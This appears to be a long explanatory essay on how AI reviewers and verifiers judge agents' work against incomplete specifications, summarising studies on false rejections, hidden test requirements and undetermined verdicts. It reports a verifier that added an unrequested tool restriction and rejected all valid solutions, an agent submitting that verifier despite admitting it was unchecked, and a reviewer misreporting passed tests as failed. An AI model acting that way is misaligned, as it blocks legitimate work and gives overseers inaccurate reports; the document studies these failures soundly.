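A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that rejects everything, approves everything or tosses a coin scores 0.

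When the verdict depends on a detail the specification omits, separation is 0. The reviewer can't tell the accountant from the warehouse manager, so it rejects an export that uses the order date with the same probability r for both. A stricter instruction raises r, so the reviewer rejects more exports that are wrong for the manager, but also more that are right for the accountant.

Suppose that the right verdict depends on such gaps for 20% of acceptable work and 20% of unacceptable work, and that the reviewer judges everything else perfectly. It rejects 0.8 + 0.2r of the unacceptable work and 0.2r of the acceptable work, so separation is 0.8 whatever r is. At r = 0 the reviewer misses a fifth of the bad work, and at r = 1 it catches all of it but also rejects a fifth of the good work. A reviewer that must approve or reject can't get a separation above 0.8 without more information, leaving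 aside what the author agent's choices may reveal about the user's intent.

Real reviewers also make mistakes on points the specification settles, so their separation is already lower, and a badly chosen instruction can reduce it further.

### Five models reviewing correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both errors on short Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. They paired each of more than 700 task descriptions with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models received a description and one program at a time, with no tests to run, and judged whether the code met the requirement.

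The researchers used three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows the HumanEval results as the percentage of correct programs rejected, followed by the percentage of buggy programs accepted.

| Reviewer | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
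|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o caught all four of the buggy programs it had accepted when asked only for a verdict, but it also rejected 120 correct programs, up from 43. Its separation fell from 0.71 to 0.27, so the prompt made it much worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's separation fell less, from 0.71 to 0.63. All five models had lower separation with the longest prompt than with the shortest, on both HumanEval and MBPP.

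Asking only for an explanation had less consistent effects. It made Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly better on HumanEval, while Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs but accepted twice as many buggy ones.

It isn't clear why the longest prompt did so much damage. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for repairs may push a model towards finding faults or imply a stricter standard than the task itself. They tested one wording of each prompt, so the wording could explain some of the effect. The problem still matters in practice, because a team that wants useful findings from its reviewer will naturally ask for explanations and suggested fixes.

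All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks are small, self-contained functions, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would reject a correct change in a large project.

### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by the main reason given. In 14.1% of them, the model added a requirement that was not in the task. In 48.2%, it claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could check. In 13.2%, it claimed that there were errors at boundaries, such as using "less than" instead of "at most", and in 11.7% it misread the task description.

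The remaining 12.8% included complaints about unspecified edge cases, assumed input types, style and speed. Even if all of these came from gaps in the specification, they and the added requirements would account for only about 27% of the false rejections. Most of the errors therefore seem to be ordinary mistakes about programs that met a clear enough description, and a better specification would not have prevented them.

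That conclusion is less secure than the percentages make it seem, because a reviewer that silently fills a gap in the specification could report its objection as a logic error. In Lahiri's example, the request to remove duplicates from a list is ambiguous. A reviewer that reads it as removing every number that repeats will say that a program that keeps one copy of each has faulty logic. The reviewer won't say that it added a requirement, because it didn't identify the other reading.

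In such a case the rejection may not be a mistake. Jin and Chen count the benchmark's reference program as correct but acknowledge that its behaviour may be only one of several valid ones. MBPP's descriptions are especially terse, which might help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked only for a verdict, rejected 58.5% of the correct programs on MBPP and 26.2% on HumanEval. Jin and Chen did not test that explanation.

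The written explanations also sometimes contradict the verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. Of the 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews, 93% were rejections whose explanations suggested the code was fine. By contrast, 88% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 147 contradictions were approvals whose explanations pointed to a fault, which a team reading only the verdict would miss.

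### Testing the reviewer's proposed repair

A suggested repair can be useful if somebody runs it. Jin and Chen built a filter that, whenever a reviewer rejects a program, runs the original and the reviewer's repair on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. The filter overturns the rejection if both programs pass and produce the same outputs, because the repair changed nothing that matters, or if the original passes and the repair fails. If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.

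The filter reduced the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The false acceptance rate rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model on any of the three benchmarks. The filter therefore made the models much better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, which a change in strictness alone would not do.

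Part of the improvement comes from using the benchmark's own tests, which the reference programs pass, and a reviewer of new work usually has no such tests. The filter also depends on the task description being right. In the order export, the reviewer's repair would include cancelled orders, and tests written from the word "all" would require all twelve of the test customer's orders. The delivered program would fail and the repair would pass, so the filter would keep the false rejection and a test result would support it.

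### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

Tests can also enforce requirements that nobody wrote down. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes hidden test instances from hidden requirements. A hidden test instance applies a published requirement to a case that the author agent hasn't seen. In the order export, this could be a customer with 40 orders whom the agent never used as an example. Withholding such cases is good practice because it stops an agent from writing a program that works only for known examples. A test that accepts only a file called "orders.csv" would enforce a hidden requirement, because nothing in the request specified that name.

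Du and colleagues used this distinction to audit CooperBench, a benchmark in which agents add interacting features to the same software project. They found 38 families of problems in which the public task description and the tests did not fit together. By their own classification, 21 families were definite defects and 12 were ambiguities, while five had no such label. The examples below come from their inventory, but the grouping uses the kinds of gap described earlier:

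| Kind of gap | What the task description said | What the tests required |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | How to handle JSON and CSV, two data formats | Support for a third format, YAML |
| Ambiguity | Colons and hyphens can both act as separators | No mixing of the two |
| Conflict | One feature keeps a file's read-only setting when saving a copy, and the other makes the copy writable by default | Both behaviours in the same save operation |
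| Outdated text | New wording has to name two software libraries | The older wording, which names only one |
| Latitude | A loading indicator may go in either of two places | Only one of those places |

In the outdated example, the old text is in the tests rather than the request. A reviewer that approved a program with the new wording would be right about the task, but a benchmark that used the tests as ground truth would record a false acceptance. The same would happen if a reviewer approved a program that supported JSON and CSV but not YAML.

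CooperBench scores pairs of features, so one faulty test can affect many results. A test that required the exact message "Editing failed", which the task never mentioned, affected 11 pairs. The audit excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs (28%), for reasons that include ambiguities and conflicts as well as unstated requirements.

Three systems that other researchers had already tested passed 28–30% of the excluded pairs, compared with 59–74% of the pairs that remained. Some of the excluded pairs may have been harder for other reasons, but many of the failures on them are weak evidence that the code didn't do what the task asked.

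Du and colleagues also have a conflict of interest, because the exclusions improved the relative position of their own system on CooperBench. On the unfiltered pairs, it scored 0.5 percentage points below the best of the three systems they compared it with, but on the 469 pairs that remained, it scored 4.7 points above that system. Their published list lets others check each exclusion, but an independent audit would be more convincing.

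Some benchmarks hide requirements deliberately. In *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build browser games, each task has six public requirements and four hidden ones. The hidden requirements include edge cases and interactions between parts of the game, and all of them are supposed to follow naturally from the public description.

That rule makes the hidden requirements fairer than a secret file name, because good developers do have to work out things that nobody spells out. But it also makes the benchmark's result depend on what someone considers natural, and the person who wrote the requirement already knows the answer. An agent that drew a different but reasonable conclusion from the description would fail just as one that never considered the matter would.

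### A verifier with a rule of its own

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on a related task. Agents write *verifiers*, programs that accept or reject completed work, instead of giving verdicts themselves. Each agent receives the same instructions and environment as an agent asked to do the work, but no reference solution. The benchmark then runs each verifier on several valid and invalid solutions, including deliberate attempts to fool it. It covers 222 tasks and 4,993 test cases.

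In one task, set in a simulated bank, an agent had to submit a credit card application for a customer and record why the customer had wanted to close an account. Its permitted tools included a read-only lookup of the customer's past disputes.

GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier for this task that used a list of allowed tools to block unrelated changes to the customer's records. The list omitted the dispute lookup, so the verifier treated that harmless step as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions before checking whether they had completed the task.

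The public list of tools included the lookup, so the error was not in the task description. GPT-6 Astra had added a restriction that contradicted information it already had. The error is easy to see in the verifier's code, but a model that applied the same rule without writing it out and answered "reject" might leave no trace of it.

GPT-6 Astra did try to test the verifier, but its supposedly valid example never used the dispute lookup, and it failed anyway because the agent had used up its allowance for running things in the environment. The agent admitted it had not finished checking whether the verifier would accept valid work, but submitted the verifier anyway.

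Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers in detail. In eight of them, the agent never got a valid example to pass. In the other eight, the examples passed, but they all happened to satisfy the verifier's unjustified rule, so the tests could not expose it. They chose the 16 to explain observed failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

Overall, the verifiers were clearly biased towards rejection. Across 19 models, they accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra scored best overall, at 67.4% and 94.6%, a separation of about 0.62.

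Most of the false rejections (88–96% in records from nine of the models) came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task, valid or not. A team that checked only whether bad work got through would rate such a verifier highly. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attempts to fool them, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

Giving the agent more time to reason did not solve the problem. On tasks that required calling the right tools, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting led its verifiers to accept 63 more valid solutions and reject none they had accepted before. They also accepted 128 more invalid solutions and corrected only three earlier mistakes of this kind. The overall score on these tasks still improved slightly because there were about three times as many invalid solutions as valid ones.

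Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in a verifier to the instructions or the rules of the environment, then testing the verifier with a solution that differs in a way the task permits. In the bank example, a valid solution that used the dispute lookup would have exposed the mistake. Yin and colleagues did not test whether this advice works. It also can't help with a permitted choice that nobody recorded, since the person testing the verifier must know what the task permits.

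These results suggest that newer models can still treat one way of completing a task as the only way. They aren't a replication of Jin and Chen's study, because writing a program that judges many solutions is a different task from judging a single one.

### Approving patches with something missing

On the opposite error, *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well older or smaller models can review the work of newer coding agents. Its main set contains 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve real problem reports in Python projects. The projects' official tests, which neither the agent nor the reviewer saw, determined whether each attempt was acceptable. By that standard, 101 were defective, and 76 of those left out some required behaviour.

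In the plainest form of specification-only review, the reviewer saw only the problem report and the patch (the lines of code the agent had changed). Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with such omissions in a 32-patch set that the researchers used for design decisions. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects. Both models rejected almost no acceptable patches, mainly because they rejected almost no patches of any kind.

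A patch shows what an agent changed, so missing behaviour is easy to overlook. One problem report concerned a filter in the web framework Django that was supposed to accept only True and False. GPT-5.4 added a check for those two values and a sensible-looking test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check also accepted 1. Llama 3.1 8B approved the patch in all five of its votes.

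A reviewer who knew Python well could have worked out from the report that the check should reject the number 1, so this omission, unlike the order export's missing two-year limit, did not come from a gap.

Giving the reviewer the agent's full record of its work did not reliably help. None of the six reviewers that Guo and colleagues tested did best with the full record, and Qwen 2.5 32B caught only 17% of omissions with it. An agent that never considered a case is unlikely to have mentioned it in the record.

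### Lists of possible omissions

A natural remedy is to give the reviewer a list of things that might be missing. Guo and colleagues first tested this by taking correct patches and deleting something important, such as the code for one case. On 15 especially difficult examples, a note naming the missing piece raised the share of omissions that GPT-4.1 caught from 53% to 100%, and the share that Llama 3.1 8B caught from 7% to 100%.

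Those notes were always right, because the researchers knew what they had deleted. In ordinary use, software has to guess what might be missing, and its guesses will also cover things that nobody required. Guo and colleagues gave reviewers organised notes on the changed code, the task requirements and possible omissions, without checking whether the warnings were true. They then repeated the review with the results of the official tests. The table shows what happened on 122 GPT-5.4 patches that they had kept separate from their design work:

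| Reviewer | Unchecked notes: defective patches rejected | Unchecked notes: acceptable patches rejected | Official results: defective patches rejected | Official results: acceptable patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
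| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the unchecked notes, separation ranged from −0.05 to 0.10. The reviewers rejected many more defective patches than when they saw only the patch, but they rejected acceptable patches almost as often, so their verdicts did little to distinguish good patches from defective ones.

The notes for the Django patch included a warning that the agent's check could behave unexpectedly with 0 and 1, and Llama 3.1 8B now rejected the patch in all five votes. This is weak evidence that the notes worked, because with the same kind of notes, the model also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches in the main set.

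An unchecked list of possible omissions therefore mostly makes a specification-only reviewer stricter. It might prompt the reviewer to ask whether the order export should have a time limit, but it would also prompt questions about the file name, the currency symbol and the column order. If the reviewer treats every question as a defect, it will reject work that the user would accept.

### Checked evidence

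Giving reviewers the official test results lowered both error rates for five of the six. The exception was Qwen 2.5 72B, which caught many more defects but still rejected almost half of the acceptable patches. In a later check of 198 such rejections, the review usually listed the tests as failed while quoting a line that showed they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend letting software act on a clear test result instead of having a model interpret it.

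The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers also used the official tests to decide which patches were acceptable, so a reviewer could get everything right by copying the test result. Guo and colleagues present the experiment as an upper bound on what a reviewer could do with decisive evidence, and note that official tests aren't available when a team reviews new work.

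They therefore tried to produce comparable evidence without the official tests. A model wrote a new test from the problem report and the patch, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the original code because the requested behaviour was missing. The system then ran the test on the patched code, accepting the patch if the test passed and rejecting it if the test still failed. Patches that neither simpler checks nor generated tests could decide went to Llama 3.1 8B.

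On 121 GPT-5.4 patches, this system rejected 76% of the defective ones and 66% of the acceptable ones, a difference of only 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B caused 19 of the 21 false rejections.

Guo and colleagues note that failed generated tests were more informative than passed ones. When the system rejected a patch because a generated test failed, it was right 82% of the time, but when it accepted a patch because the test passed, it was right only 30% of the time. However, 74% of the 121 patches were defective, so rejecting patches at random would have been right 74% of the time and accepting them at random 26%. The share of defective patches may have been different among those that reached the generated tests, but on these figures even a failed test adds only modest evidence.

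Generated tests made the same two kinds of error as the reviewers. In one Django task, the test checked only part of the required behaviour, so a defective patch passed. In another, the test required more than the problem report did, so even the project's official fix failed. Running a test therefore doesn't show whether the user has the requirement it checks. For example, running the order export can show that it produces ten rows, but the user still has to say whether that is the right number.

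### When hidden tests define acceptable work

Guo and colleagues treat a patch as defective if it fails the official tests. If those tests enforce a hidden requirement, as some in CooperBench did, a patch that follows the problem report can count as an omission. A reviewer that accepts the patch appears to have missed a defect, even one that couldn't be found by reading the report carefully. The study doesn't separate these cases from omissions like the one in Django, so it can't show how many of the missed defects were due to gaps in the problem reports.

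Official tests can also be too weak. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR's maintainers reviewed. A formal specification can cover every possible input, while tests cover only some. For one task, about a histogram that extended beyond the edge of its plot, the specification requires the plot's limits to match the outermost points exactly, whatever those points are.

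Ma and colleagues compared patches by Claude Opus 4.8 with these specifications and found that about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. A study that used the tests as its standard would count those patches as acceptable and penalise a reviewer for rejecting them.

The formal specifications aren't a perfect standard either. Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches intent expressed in ordinary language. The agent that wrote each specification could see the official patch and the hidden tests as well as the problem report. If the patch made an arbitrary choice about something the report left open, the specification could have made that choice a requirement. The researchers used several checks for overly strict specifications, but one of the main ones compared the specification with the code after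 the official fix, which would contain the same choice.

Supplying a correct formal specification raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%. Having the agent write its own specification first did not improve it, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. The most common fault was leaving part of the required behaviour unspecified.

Some of the difference could come from Claude's difficulty with formal languages, but the agent that wrote the supplied specifications had also seen the answer. The researchers removed file names and other clues about how to write the fix, yet a precise description of the required behaviour can still specify details that the problem report left vague. An agent that has only the report must guess those details, and writing a guess in formal language doesn't make it more likely to be what the user wanted.

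## Verdicts that can report a gap

A reviewer that can only approve or reject has to guess what the user means by "date". It can report the gap in the specification only if it has more than two verdicts to choose from.

### Four verdicts for each requirement

Most requests contain both settled and open points, so the reviewer judges one requirement at a time. Three of its verdicts come from the test of reasonable readings described earlier, and a fourth covers missing evidence:

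- **Met.** The result passes under every reasonable reading.
- **Violated.** The result fails under every reasonable reading.
- **Undetermined (specification).** The text is silent or ambiguous, and reasonable readings give different answers.
- **Undetermined (evidence).** The text is clear, but the reviewer lacks a fact about the result, such as the output of a test it couldn't run.

The two undetermined verdicts need different remedies. When the specification is the problem, the user has to make a decision, because testing can't reveal which date the accountant wants. When evidence is missing, someone has to run another check, and asking the user would waste their time because they have already said what they want. If both verdicts shared a single "unsure" label, the reader would have to work out which remedy applies.

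When both problems affect the same requirement, the user's decision should usually come first, since it can make the check unnecessary. If "date" means the order date, nobody needs to check whether the shop's shipping records are complete.

A result normally has to satisfy all its requirements, so the verdicts are easy to combine. If the work violates any requirement, it goes back to the author agent. If it violates none but some are undetermined, it waits for a decision or a check. The reviewer approves it only when it meets every requirement.

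### The order export, point by point

Suppose the author agent used UTC for the dates, and the test database contains only delivered and cancelled orders. The reviewer has the sentence "Export all of a customer's orders as CSV, with date, amount and status" and the program that leaves out cancelled orders.

| Point | What the reviewer finds | Verdict | Is the verdict right for this user? |
|---|---|---|---|
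| Format | The request asks for CSV, and the file is CSV | Met | Yes |
| Amount | Every row has an amount | Met | Yes |
| Status | Every row has a status, but no test order is still in transit | Undetermined (evidence) | Yes, another test will settle it |
| Date | The file uses the order date, and "date" could also mean the shipping date | Undetermined (specification) | Yes, the user has to choose |
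| Time zone | A date depends on a time zone, and the request doesn't name one | Undetermined (specification) | Yes, the user has to choose |
| File name | Nothing in the request concerns the name | No verdict | Yes, any reasonable name will do |
| Cancelled orders | The request has "all", but the file has ten of the twelve orders | Violated | No, the user agreed to leave them out |
| Period | The request has "all", and the file covers every year | Met | No, the user wanted two years |

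The file name gets no verdict because the request contains no requirement to judge.

The scheme doesn't help with the last two points, where the word "all" gives a clear answer that is wrong for this user. "Violated" at least alerts someone who may remember the agreement to the cancelled orders. No verdict can reveal the two-year limit, and "met" looks just as reliable for the period as for the file format.

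### Unfounded claims and undecidable ones

Legal procedure also separates a claim that fails from one that nobody has decided. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could pass the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. None passed, because they all failed the written part, in which candidates draft a ruling from a case description.

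A ruling on a company's appeal involves a formal assessment of matters such as whether the company appealed in time and paid the correct fee, and a substantive assessment of whether its allegations are justified. A company that appeals too late loses at the formal stage, before anyone has assessed its allegations. Similarly, "violated" should mean that the reviewer examined a requirement and found that the result fails it, and "undetermined" should mean that the reviewer could not make that assessment.

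The exam's case descriptions sometimes left out facts needed for the formal assessment, such as whether the company's representative had attached a power of attorney. Karp and colleagues built their system to treat a condition as met when the relevant facts were missing. If the description suggested that a condition had not been met, the system wrote in the ruling that the company had been asked to correct the problem and had done so in time, unless the description clearly ruled this out.

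This default makes some sense in an exam, where the descriptions clearly indicate relevant details and often omit irrelevant ones. In a real case, the power of attorney may be missing, and the right response is to look for it in the files. The researchers explain their default in the paper, but someone who read only the ruling would see the correction stated as fact. This is silent completion, although the designers, rather than the model, chose the assumption.

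### When a rubric supports a verdict

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exact test of whether a judge's verdict between two answers follows from the written criteria in a rubric. The rubric supports a winner only if the same answer wins under every weighting of the criteria that the rubric allows.

In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Answer B gives one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria but doesn't fix how much each one counts:

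| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Total for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

The rubric allows both weightings and everything between them, so A's lead ranges from +0.40 to −0.40 and neither answer has the rubric's support.

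In general, let x_k be +1 if A does better on criterion k, −1 if B does better and 0 if they tie. Let w_k be the weight of that criterion. A's lead is then

lead = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

The rubric supports A if A scores higher than B under every allowed weighting, and supports B if B always scores higher. Otherwise the judge should not name a winner.

If an application still needs a winner, somebody can add a premise, such as that the first two criteria together matter more than the last two. A would then win under every remaining weighting, and anyone who disagreed with the verdict could see which premise to dispute. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner without stating the premise the choice requires.

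### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to measure how often judges do this. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units. Software checked each answer for correctness, completeness, format, length and a required word. In 1,345 pairs the criteria conflict, with each answer better than the other on at least one. In 2,566 pairs one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and in the other 289 the two answers are equal on all of them.

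In the main test, the judges saw a list showing which answer had done better on each criterion, but not the answers themselves. They could choose an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and they had to label every conflict "underdetermined". The rule prohibited them from inventing weights or counting which answer had won more criteria.

Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, correctly judged all the equal pairs and all the pairs with a clear winner. But they still chose a winner in some of the conflicts, from 9% for Mistral Small 24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

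The researchers then swapped the order of the two answers and repeated the test. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer both times, and it was always the one that had won more criteria, as the prohibited majority rule would dictate. Other choices depended on the order, and in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first both times. The 9–81% range therefore includes a good deal of position bias as well as apparent preferences about the criteria.

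Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning on judged every possible pattern of five criteria in three formats, and they broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts. They got all 3,402 judgements on the other patterns right, so they weren't simply declining to choose. In one of the two violations, the model identified the four-to-one split but still chose the majority's answer.

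A reasoning model can still fill the gap if it has no explicit rule. GPT-6.1 Sol made 400 judgements by reading the actual answers for 200 conflicts in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never chose a winner. When the rubric left the trade-offs open, it chose one in 176 of the 400 judgements (44%). In 119 of those (29.8% of the 400), it didn't state the premise behind its choice.

GPT-6.1 Sol reported a conflict in all 176 of these verdicts, and in 153 its scores matched the verified ones on every criterion, so misreading the answers doesn't explain most of them. The comparison between the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the researchers also changed the required output format.

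A verdict that follows from the rubric can still be wrong for the person it is meant to serve. In another dataset, people scored pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. When Pan and colleagues applied their rule to each person's own scores, the winning answer contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they applied the same rule to the average scores of three other people, the winning answer contradicted the original person's preference in 28.8% of comparisons.

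### From comparing answers to reviewing one piece of work

The support test applies to specification-only review if readings of the specification replace weightings. It then defines "met" and "violated" the same way as the four-verdict scheme.

The percentages carry over much less well, partly because requirements in a specification usually don't trade off. An export without amounts fails no matter how good its dates are. Trade-offs appear mainly when two requirements conflict, as with the ten and twelve rows, or when someone requests competing qualities, such as brevity and thoroughness in a report.

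The judges in the main test also had an easier job than a reviewer does. They received the conflict in a list of five entries, whereas a reviewer has to notice that "date" has two readings before it can decide whether they matter. The result of 2 violations in 9,720 shows that reasoning models can follow a clear rule about when to withhold a verdict, but not how many gaps they would find in an ordinary request. The 29.8% is closer to a reviewer's situation, but it comes from conflicts the researchers constructed, so it isn't an estimate for real specifications.

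### Offering another verdict is not enough

Models often take a side even when one of the available verdicts lets them decline. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims with evidence collected by human annotators. The models could label each claim "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but contained a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models chose "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

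Xu also tested four newer models individually on 150 claims that the dataset labels "conflicting". The models labeled 21% to 48% of these claims "supported" or "refuted", even though the prompt listed when to use "conflicting", prohibited reducing such claims to one side and gave three worked examples. With a prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels, they did so for 59% to 64% of the claims. A team that only adds "undetermined" to its reviewer's list of labels should therefore expect the reviewer to often choose another label when "undetermined" is correct.

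The models made the same kind of error on 9% to 29% of claims without enough evidence, though the dataset had only 35 such claims. Xu separates the two errors because they need different remedies. Looking for more evidence can help when some is missing, but not when the model already has evidence for both sides. The undetermined verdicts divide in much the same way, though conflicting evidence about a fact differs from an ambiguous requirement. The rates are only indirect evidence about how reviewers handle specifications.

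The results also depend on the dataset's labels, which are hard to confirm. Two people rechecked 20 of the claims for Xu. One would have kept the "conflicting" label on three claims, and the other on two different ones. Reviewers and users may disagree just as much about which requirements are open.

Using several reviewers can hide a gap that one of them found. The panel that judged the face-mask claim decided by majority vote. In 13 of 27 cases where it wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim, one of the three models had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. Treating a claim as conflicting whenever any model did so raised the share of conflicting claims recognised from 77% to 89%, but reduced the share of one-sided claims judged correctly from 78% to 67%.

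Even when models use the extra verdict, their judgement may not improve. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, had models check an agent's planned actions before it carried them out. Adding a "defer" option turned many rejections into deferrals, but the models were no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

The reasons for the deferrals were still useful. Of the 19 deferrals on correct eight-step plans, 18 cited missing information, and the experiment had in fact withheld the results of the earlier steps. In a separate test, Han and colleagues supplied those results to one model, and the share of correct eight-step plans it rejected fell from 94% to 29%. The verdict "undetermined (evidence)" is meant for cases like this, where the reviewer needs evidence it wasn't given.

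### What a reviewer must show

An obvious objection to these verdicts is that they let a reviewer avoid work. Checking whether the export handles every order correctly takes effort, while "the request is unclear" takes none and is hard to disprove. The reviewer should therefore have to support the verdict in three ways:

1. Quote the words that leave the point open.
2. Name two readings that a reasonable user could have in mind.
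3. Show a case in which the result is right under one reading and wrong under the other.

For "date", the readings are the day the customer ordered and the day the shop shipped, and the case could be an order placed on 30 June and shipped on 2 July. The time zone also passes, with "date" again as the quoted word and the Berlin order from just after midnight as the case. The file name fails at the first step because no words in the request relate to it.

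The third step is the hardest to fake because someone can run the case to check it. It also filters out harmless ambiguities. For example, "date" is harmless in a shop that sells only instant downloads, because the reviewer would find no order on which the readings differ.

To support a claim that evidence is missing, the reviewer should name the check that would settle the point and explain why it couldn't run it. For the status column, that check is a test with an order in transit, which the database doesn't contain. If the reviewer could have created such an order, it should have.

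A pedantic reviewer could easily meet these conditions by reading "amount" as the number of items and finding an order where that differs from the price, so somebody still has to judge which readings are reasonable.

Vague words create the same difficulty. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish words with several meanings, such as "harmful", from words with one meaning and a blurred boundary, such as "tall". If a user asks for a "fast" export, a reviewer can always pick one time limit that the export meets and another that it misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn against models that settle contested terms on people's behalf, but they accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful. An export that takes a fifth of a second is fast under any limit a shop owner is likely to have in mind, so the reviewer should mark the requirement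 as met.

Some evidence suggests that asking models for quotations helps them recognize conflicting evidence. In a new session, Xu asked the models whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had earlier taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported both only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so their answers aren't reliable.

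Using this step to improve the verdict worked less well. When the models listed the evidence on each side before choosing a label, three of the four took a side on fewer conflicting claims, but most of the errors remained. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer of these errors but also wrongly labelled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. Requiring a case in which two readings differ might have prevented some of those false alarms, but Xu didn't require one. None of these studies tested the three conditions together on specifications.

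### Coverage and selective error

A reviewer that can leave points undecided needs two measures of performance:

coverage = decided points / all points

selective error = wrong decisions / decided points

A point counts as decided if the verdict is "met" or "violated". In the order export, the reviewer gave seven verdicts and decided four points (the format, the amount, the cancelled orders and the period), so its coverage is 57%. Two of the four decisions are wrong for the user, so its selective error is 50%. Only the user can supply the selective error, because the reviewer cannot know that those two decisions were wrong.

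Either number is misleading alone. A reviewer can lower its error by deciding only the easiest points, or raise its coverage by guessing. Xu reports both for the panel of three models on 285 claims:

| Panel | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| Without a "conflicting" label | 84.6% | 60.6% |
| With the label | 39.6% | 31.0% |
| With the label, deciding only when average confidence is at least 0.90 | 28.8% | 20.7% |

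Higher coverage isn't always better. According to the dataset, only 100 of the 285 claims were clearly supported or refuted, so a perfect panel would have had 35% coverage and no errors. The first panel reached 84.6% only by ruling on many claims that it should have left undecided.

Adding the label also reduced the panel's accuracy on one-sided claims from 95% to 78%. The confidence threshold reduced it further, to 65%, and was a poor way to find the remaining errors. Of the 28 conflicting claims on which the panel had taken a side, 24 had an average confidence of at least 0.85. A model can be very confident in a verdict even when the evidence doesn't settle the claim, so a confidence score can't replace an explicit check for gaps.

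When a team adds a premise so that its reviewer can decide more points, it should report the error on those points separately. Pan and colleagues reported this error separately for a set of 30,425 comparisons in which people had scored two models on four criteria and chosen an overall winner or a tie. Their strict rule, which names a winner only when no criterion points the other way, decided 78.0% of the comparisons. Where the person had also named a winner, the rule's verdict differed from theirs in 0.9% of cases. Adding the premise that three criteria can outweigh a fourth raised coverage to 80.5% and the overall error only to 1.0%, but the error on the newly decided comparisons was 3.9%.

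## Settling a reported gap and recording the answer

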